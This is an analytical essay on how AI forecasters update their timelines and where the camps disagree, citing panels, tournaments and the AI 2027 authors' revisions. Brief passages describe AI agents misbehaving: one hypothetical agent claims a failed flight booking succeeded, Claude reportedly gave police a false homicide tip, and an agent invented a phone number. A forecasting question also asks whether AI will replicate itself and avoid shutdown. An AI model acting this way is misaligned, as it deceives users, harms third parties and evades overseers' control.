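Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 70 percent chance means odds of 7 to 3. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if one view is true than if the other is.

Suppose an enthusiast gives rapid change a probability of 70 percent and a skeptic gives it 10 percent. A new model then does something that is 1.5 times as likely if rapid change is coming as it is otherwise. The enthusiast should move to 78 percent and the skeptic to 14 percent. Both have taken the evidence fully into account, yet they are now slightly further apart. A result 25 times as likely under rapid change would instead move them to 98 and 74 percent, and both would then consider rapid change more likely than not.

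Several weak results together can change an estimate a lot, because their ratios multiply. Six results with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 11, which is enough to raise the skeptic's estimate from 10 to 56 percent. But the ratios can be multiplied this way only if the results are independent, and six high scores by one model on similar tests are closer to one result than to six.

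People can also disagree about the ratio. Suppose test scores rise for another year while productivity figures stay flat. The enthusiast, who expects economic effects to come late, might consider this twice as likely if rapid change is near as if it is not, and move from 70 to 82 percent. The skeptic might see it as a sign that the tests do not measure useful work, consider it half as likely if rapid change is near, and move from 10 to 5 percent. The same evidence has widened the gap between them from 60 points to 77, though neither has reasoned badly. To get closer, they would have to argue about what each view predicts.

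### A panel that answered twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. Its surveys also cover members of the public and superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they set it up because public debates about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to check. The team includes Narayanan and the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

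In the summer of 2025, and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists estimated how much AI would matter by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed.

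About 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15 percent went up and 11 percent went down by more than a point. Those who stayed within a point may still have revised their estimates meaningfully, because a full point is the distance from credit cards to electricity. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 percent, and many of them could have got there with a small change. The 11 percent are more surprising, since they lowered their expectations as coding agents took off. Some of this may be noise, because people seldom give exactly the same answer when they are asked a hard question twice.

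The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition. A commercial system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates exclude the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so the experts' overall even-odds date is later than 2050, probably in the late 2050s.

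AI systems nearly reached one of the panel's forecasts before the survey closed. The median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR put an early version of Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, somewhat below the four hours that Naam gives. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2028. The best measured value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. If that doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in about ten months. The experts must therefore have expected a marked slowdown, unless they doubted that METR could still measure such long horizons.

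People can also make similar forecasts for very different reasons, as participants did in an earlier wave described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Some thought high valuations and the rush to build data centers were signs of a bubble. Others expected better agents to let companies raise revenue sharply without hiring. A fall in AI share prices would presumably change the two groups' forecasts by different amounts.

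### The tournament of 2022

Forecasters had underestimated AI before. Between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to make predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and to try to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

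| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The results surprised both groups, but the experts had considered the MATH result 2.3 times as likely as the superforecasters had, and the ratios for the other three are about 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Treated as a single surprise, they favor the experts by a factor of two or three. Applying the updating rule to each result separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The ratios multiply to about 65, so someone who began with no opinion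 about which group understood AI progress better would end up almost certain that it was the experts.

Superforecasters and experts both expected far more progress in green technology than occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so neither group was cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

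Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so their success may offer only limited support for enthusiasts' reliance on extending trends.

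The tournament's organizers wanted to know whether good short-term forecasters hold distinctive views about the long term. They found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks. The experts' better record of predicting AI test results therefore gives little reason to adopt their views about the rest of the century. Medium-term accuracy can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

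### Predictions for 2025

A group with much bolder expectations predicted test scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey of 421 people, whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through the social network X and its own monthly newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual figure was 40.7. They overestimated the score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88 percent forecast, 80.9 actual) and underestimated the score on the cybersecurity test Cybench (62 percent forecast, 82 actual).

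The forecasters were much further off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct one, most people would have forecast about $19 billion at best. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts followed the same pattern, somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. This runs against the common belief that people overestimate AI's practical use.

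The respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The year's results fit both groups' views about equally well (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so they gave neither group much reason to change its estimate. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still differ by decades about when AGI will arrive if they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take several decades.

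### Two authors of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published enough dated forecasts to show how individuals change their estimates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists both men's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. They also forecast an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

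| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | — | — |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | — | — |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | — | — |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | — | — |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

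Kokotajlo first pushed his estimate back in February 2025. His main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing the real work. He suspected that slower gains from larger training runs had already shaped his intuitions. In July, Lifland pushed his own estimate back by two years, after correcting errors in the *AI 2027* forecasting model and after METR found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI.

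Some of the revisions corrected mistakes in forecasts rather than reflecting news about AI. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that the first *AI 2027* model left out how improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Including this made its predicted dates one to two years later. The correction was right, but it accounted for a difficulty that had existed all along.

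Newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. The Guardian and others compared 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with newer figures of a different kind, such as Kokotajlo's median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median falls after its most likely year, so comparing the two suggests a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

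By April 2026 both men had reversed direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their medians earlier, by more than a year for the automated coder and by about a year and a half for AGI. METR had published a new version of its tests, and the latest models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become popular quickly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

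One of the changes was mostly a matter of judgment. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80 percent time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the milestone about six months closer. He may be right, but another forecaster could have seen the same model and kept the requirement at three years.

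### A different measure

In August the two forecasters and their colleague Brendan Halstead tried to rely less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version of their method, the part of the speedup above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were already working twice as fast, that this excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to a speedup of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

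The date depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lowest estimate from METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound. If that were the true speedup, the excess would have to double nearly nine times to grow from 0.04 to 19, which would put the date in the spring of 2030. The difference of almost two years comes from uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from this method, from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be, because he chose the main numbers for all three. The update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

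The forecasters had moved their dates slightly earlier and clarified what the dates mean. From August on, the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. This makes them harder to check, because a missed date might only mean that someone slowed the work down. As of late November, the AI Futures Project's blog listed no newer timelines update, so the published dates predate METR's findings about Anthropic.

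### How *AI 2027* has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared their scenario with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the pace of progress relative to the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress was roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted, and they judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

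The predictions in AI 2027 had an uneven record. It forecast a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation months later than predicted. Time horizons kept pace with a typical run of the original forecasting model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. They grew only 66 percent as fast as the published graph showed, because the graph contained an error.

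The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, and then across categories. Averaging the individual predictions directly makes the scenario look better, at 75 percent. But the two-step method is reasonable, because almost half of the predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Lifland and colleagues had dropped some older predictions, including incorrect ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. They also judged the scenario less accurate about mid-2026 than about early 2026. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The scenario's worst error was about public attention. A survey that asked Americans to name the country's biggest problem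 showed no rise in concern about technology.

The authors chose the measures and graded themselves, but they published their calculations for others to check. In most respects the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was still much closer to events than a forecast of little change would have been. These results count in favor of the authors' judgment about the near term, but they cannot confirm the scenario's most disputed part, the rapid acceleration after AI takes over coding, because that was not due until 2027 even at the original pace.

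### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that the model was exactly on the existing trend in capabilities, yet the public considered it a massive flop. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a surge of interest in their essay after the release and suspected that disappointed readers were moving toward their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called this strange and asked how reliable these readers' earlier evidence had been if one product could change their view of the whole trajectory of AI.

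Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep rising, so neither a disappointing model nor a brilliant one would be much evidence for or against their view. GPT-5 switches automatically to slower, more careful reasoning for some requests, which led many more people to use it. They saw this as a sign of companies doing the hard work of making models useful, and did not regard GPT-5 as a failure.

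People who had expected GPT-5 to leap above the trend had reason to lower their forecasts to match it. Concluding that progress had stopped was an overreaction, because a model that falls on the trend is more likely if the trend is continuing than if it has ended.

There were better reasons for caution at the time. Companies had trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, and many people hoped the improvement would carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight. Wiblin reports that it became clear during 2025 that this was mostly not happening. Analysts also thought that more than two thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think, which costs money each time and could not keep increasing at the same rate. On Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, the expected date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about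 a year later.

Opinion then swung back within weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 convinced tens of thousands of programmers that agents could handle substantial projects. Wiblin had just prepared a video explaining why people's estimated dates had moved later, and he afterwards said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. By July 2026 he thought that having models think for longer had contributed less to progress than people believed, which removed one reason for the earlier pessimism.

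As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the obstacles skeptics had named, such as continual learning. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI had advanced faster since September 2024 but at a roughly steady rate, so the pace was about the same when observers were disappointed as when they were excited.

Steady progress can still produce a sudden change in usefulness. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 30. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the whole task anyway. With an agent that succeeds 45 percent of the time, the task takes the programmer 63 minutes on average, which is longer than working without it. At 55 percent, the average falls to 57 minutes, and the agent starts to save time. Programmers who changed their minds about agents in December may therefore have been right both before and after.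 They would have been wrong to infer that underlying progress had stopped in August or suddenly sped up in December.

### Named changes of mind

Lifland made one of the clearest moves toward earlier dates. In 2021 he estimated about a 50 percent chance that AI would transform the world by 2060, partly because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased toward early dates. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and he moved his median to 2050. He wrote this before most participants in the persuasion tournament had finished forecasting the same two benchmarks.

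Andrej Karpathy changed his view faster, but on a narrower question. In October 2025 he called the output of AI agents "slop". In December he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." New coding tools had changed his mind about how much agents could get done, but he had not withdrawn his point about continual learning.

Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their estimates later during 2025, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026). Early that year, Amodei had said that "a country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years. His later date is notable because he runs an AI company, which has more to gain from telling investors that AGI is close. By his essays of September and November 2026, he was no longer as cautious. FutureSearch's chart shows the direction of these changes but not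 the reasons for them, and some of the forecasts fit its definition of AGI only loosely.

Most forecasters on that chart moved their estimates earlier between 2023 and the start of 2025. Over the rest of 2025, only Benjamin Todd did. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their estimates earlier.

### Whether the updates were predictable

FutureSearch points out a problem with this pattern. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next update. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 30 percent chance, but is sure that next year's models will raise their estimate to 40 percent, has reason to say 40 percent today.

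Lifland's record looks predictable in this sense. From 2021 to April 2025, his median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. He probably reacted too little to the early evidence and caught up in stages. Kokotajlo moved in the same direction, but sooner and in bigger steps. His median was about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020, and by that November he gave a 50 percent chance that events would pass a point of no return by 2030. In every forecast listed since then, his date has been between 2027 and 2030. The revisions that made headlines in 2025 and 2026 were small by comparison.

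Some movement toward later dates is predictable and harmless, because the rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim, not to a median date. Suppose a forecaster always gives AGI a 7 percent chance of arriving in the next year. The median is then always nine or ten years away, so each year without AGI pushes it back by a year. This effect may explain part of the delay on Metaculus in 2025. It cannot explain moves toward earlier dates, so a long run of those is a better sign that someone was updating too slowly.

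Forecasters who change their estimates at the same time may be responding to the same evidence, but they also influence one another. In mid-2024, Lifland moved his estimate from 2038 to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate for AI's help with coding than the staff surveys implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Such deference is often sensible, since other people may know something the forecaster has missed, but it means that a dozen forecasters who move their dates in the same quarter provide much less evidence than a dozen who reached the same conclusion separately.

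## What evidence would move each side

People who interpret the same results differently might still agree on a question whose future answer would change their minds. Forecasters call this a crux. In July 2025, members of both camps looked for one at a two-day CSET workshop, where they tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic all took part. They later wrote in a joint essay for *Asterisk* that this had surprised them.

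Carlini drafted that essay, published in November 2025, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until it represented their views. Its forecasts are a good record of what the two camps agree on, but a result that both expect would do little to show which camp is right.

### The forecasts they share

Both camps thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system, without special tuning for each test, might outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought AI might even beat ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's scores on that test suggest that progress is at least as fast as that timeline.

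Narayanan and Kapoor would not change their minds if AIs did well on the remaining benchmarks too. They think these benchmarks measure real work poorly, and they expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* also describes a gap between scores and usefulness, but a smaller one. It treats some of the tests, such as RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as important evidence of how close automated AI research is.

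The shared forecast about booking a flight to Paris uses as its standard a human travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure but will not send the customer to London by accident. Under this forecast, it would not be very surprising if in 2029 an AI still sometimes got lost on an airline's website, failed to book, and then claimed to have succeeded.

Agents still make strange mistakes. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October report in The Verge about Anthropic's evaluations and internal use of Claude. The model had submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website and given the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. These cases don't show how often an agent would fail to book a flight. People who say that such a failure would not surprise them also have not said how likely they think it is, so their forecast is hard to prove wrong.

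A riskier prediction was that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029. A year after the prediction, several results already put it in doubt.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. In September OpenAI had claimed that the same model solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread that began in 2024, the commenter anaguma relays an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had worked on the problem for a year with Alpöge, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster worried that OpenAI might have trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained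 their drafts. The account is secondhand and the worry is unproven, but if he was right, unpublished human work gave the model a head start.

Anthropic's claim in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system has a similar weakness. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Whether the forecast has already failed depends on what "independently" means. It might require an AI to choose its own question, work without human guidance, or start only from published knowledge, and none of the cases discussed here clearly meets all three conditions. AI can now produce new mathematics with limited human help, but it has not shown that it can do laboratory science as independently. If the forecast does fail early, both camps will have underestimated AI's abilities. The *AI 2027* team would have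 less to revise, because they only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. At the time, their median dates for its arrival ranged from 2030 to 2035.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. But this evidence would come too late to help anyone prepare.

### Tests that Narayanan accepted

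Narayanan had named earlier signs in his April 2025 conversation with Cotra. He prefers to judge whole worldviews by many indicators and thinks yes-or-no forecasting questions are too narrow for this. Still, several of his answers were specific enough to check.

He said that truly convincing simulations would count heavily against his view, as would the transfer of skills from games to open-ended tasks. He would be most persuaded if a model developed a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. It would also persuade him if a model became fluent in a new language from a phrasebook alone. The evidence so far supports his view, since the gains that reasoning models made in mathematics and code mostly did not carry over to messier tasks in 2025.

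Cotra also asked about an agent that could shop or plan a wedding dependably but was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said such an agent would be "super convincing", because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He had seen no sign at the time that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

Whether repeated attempts can make an agent more reliable depends on why it fails. Suppose an agent is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are random. If it works out its answer five times and acts on the majority answer, it will be right 99.1 percent of the time. But if it always fails at the same tenth of tasks, five attempts leave it at 90 percent. METR found both patterns in GPT-5, so extra attempts would have fixed only some of its failures. The CRUX agent that published an iPhone app did not pass Narayanan's test either, because it invented a phone number.

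Narayanan said his assessment would also change significantly if a personal assistant that could send emails and book flights worked well without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. That would mean half a dozen obstacles had disappeared within a year or two, and he would want to understand how. That period is almost over, and the best agents still fail unpredictably at tasks they have done before.

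Cotra also proposed watching for broad deference to AI inside AI companies, in areas such as team leadership and spending. Anthropic's automation index shows the beginnings of this in research, where AI led 26 percent of the work in August 2026 but did none of it without people. The index doesn't cover procurement or finance.

Narayanan replied that broad deference would substantially change his views on much of what he and Cotra had discussed. That is hard to reconcile with his prediction earlier in the conversation that AI would affect the rest of the world gradually "no matter what happens inside AI companies". If he meant that prediction literally, evidence from inside the companies could change his mind about AI research but not about the economy.

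### What would make enthusiasts expect a later date

The joint essay names no result that would make the *AI 2027* team move its predicted dates later. When a reader asked which observable evidence from the next two or three years would most change each camp's mind, the joint authors said only that they were working together on measures that could distinguish between the futures they expect.

Their published numbers do imply some tests. Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies imply that they will work about 6.3 times as fast with AI in August 2027. If a good trial found a speedup of only 3 by then, the part of the speedup above 1 would have doubled once in a year, instead of the expected two and a half or so doublings. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in late 2030, two and a half years later than his method predicted. Kokotajlo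 did not state this threshold, but it follows from his figures. The speedup would also be hard to measure, since METR has already had trouble recruiting developers who will work without AI.

The passage of time alone would change other forecasts. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He defined it as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. If 2027 ends without AGI and he learns nothing else, his probability of AGI by 2034 should fall to 33 percent (25 / 75). His median should move from 2034 to about 2039 if he spreads the probability evenly between 2034 and 2045.

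Some enthusiasts have already revised their economic predictions. Sam Altman said in 2026 that his industry had been "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" of AI but roughly right about the technology (Reason, *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs, but in July the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026).

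The economist David Autor suggested that the industry may have changed its tone because executives noticed the labor market changing more slowly than they expected, or because they realized that saying their product would destroy the economy was bad for business. McCrory's statement is more persuasive than most because it contradicted his own chief executive. But weak economic effects did not make Amodei more cautious about the technology, since in September he described AI progress as drastically faster. Disappointing labor data seem to change enthusiasts' views about jobs more readily than their predictions of when AGI will arrive.

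### Twenty-two people look for a crux

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a more formal search for evidence that would move each side, which the Forecasting Research Institute organized in April and May 2023. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The eleven "concerned" participants came largely through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts.

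These skeptics were more doubtful that AI would be dangerous than that it would become highly capable. Their median estimate was a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, compared with 88 percent for the concerned group.

Participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and holding one-to-one video calls in which each summarized the other's position. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Even this small convergence was partly a response to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the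 public gave to AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all to be settled by 2030. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, and each person estimated how likely the event was and how it would change their forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues then ranked the questions by how much the answer should change people's minds on average, weighted by how likely each answer was.

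Even a relatively good crux had a small effect. In one of the study's examples, a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 percent. If AI does this, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 percent. By the study's measure, learning the answer to this question gives her about 2 percent of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

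The best question for bringing the groups together was of this kind. It asked whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent:

| Answer by the end of 2030 | Skeptic's estimate | Concerned participant's estimate | Gap |
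|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

By the study's estimate, the answer would on average narrow the gap between the two participants by roughly 5 percent, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. A "yes" would widen the gap, because the concerned participant would react far more strongly. Nearly all of the expected convergence comes from a "no", which would reassure the concerned participant.

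The skeptics could not have expected to change their estimates much. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently believe they have more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already accounts for the full 0.1 percent. The median skeptic would have gone up to 1 percent after a "yes" on the METR question, but thought a "yes" only 1 percent likely.

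Several popular topics turned out to have little bearing on either group's estimates. U.S. economic growth averaging at least 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030 would not have changed the median estimate in either group. AI solving novel mathematical problems would not have changed it much either. The skeptics gave this a 20 percent chance, and the concerned group gave it 10 percent. AI had very probably done it by late 2026, although the study's exact conditions may be stricter than the general description.

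Another of the listed events may have happened. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The median forecast for a result of this sort by 2030 was 33 percent in the concerned group and 19 percent among the skeptics. Yet even after such a result, the median skeptic would put the chance of catastrophe at only 0.2 percent. Skeptics can therefore be wrong about what AI will do and, by their own account, still have little reason to give up their broader view.

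Each group's most informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. The concerned group would have lowered its estimate of extinction risk to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. The skeptics would have raised their estimate to 1 percent if the median superforecaster's rose to 5 percent or more. Relying on peers is sensible if they would move only in response to important news, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group may react late.

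The cruxes might also matter more in combination. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that nobody asked participants how they would respond if several of these events happened together. It adds that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that would bring them into agreement, because if one existed they would already disagree less.

### A result that could narrow the gap

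A later pilot survey by METR and the institute had more success with a question about speed. Soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether the pace of AI progress would triple. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines more computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

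For its growth rate to count as tripled, effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in those two years.

The experts' median probability was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. METR then asked them to suppose that by 2027 AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median rose to 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' to 18 percent, which closed most of the gap. They would have learned much less from high scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027.

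Such an impressive result would hardly change the experts' median, which is odd. They may already have thought it likely, or individuals' estimates may change more than the median does. With so few participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, the exact figures mean little. But the survey suggests that many skeptics about speed would change their views in response to a realistic test of research.

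Current agents are well short of that result. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, human reviewers rejected both papers that agents had six days to write. METR's own estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is closer to the survey's threshold but covers only one company.

Even if AI progress became three times faster, the two groups would still disagree about its consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18 percent, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher probabilities if AI progress became three or ten times faster, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such a speedup to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters expected physical limits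 and human intervention to hold back its effects, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### Public wagers

Both parties to a bet must agree in advance on what would count against them. The bet between Marcus and Brundage uses ten specific tasks. Marcus's own report that AI had done none of them is weaker evidence than a neutral judge's opinion would be.

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer challenged Scott Alexander to bet $5,000 on whether the economy would still be normal in three years. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously only when people can show him the effects. If Cotra is right that the effects will come late, this kind of evidence would be the last to arrive.

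Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a market on a play-money forecasting site, lists 17 conditions. All must hold on February 14, 2029, for deBoer to win. They include:

- unemployment of no more than 18 percent;
- real GDP between 30 percent below and 35 percent above its level in February 2026;
- growth in labor productivity of no more than 8 percent in any year or 20 percent over the three years;
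- no official occupational category that has lost half its jobs.

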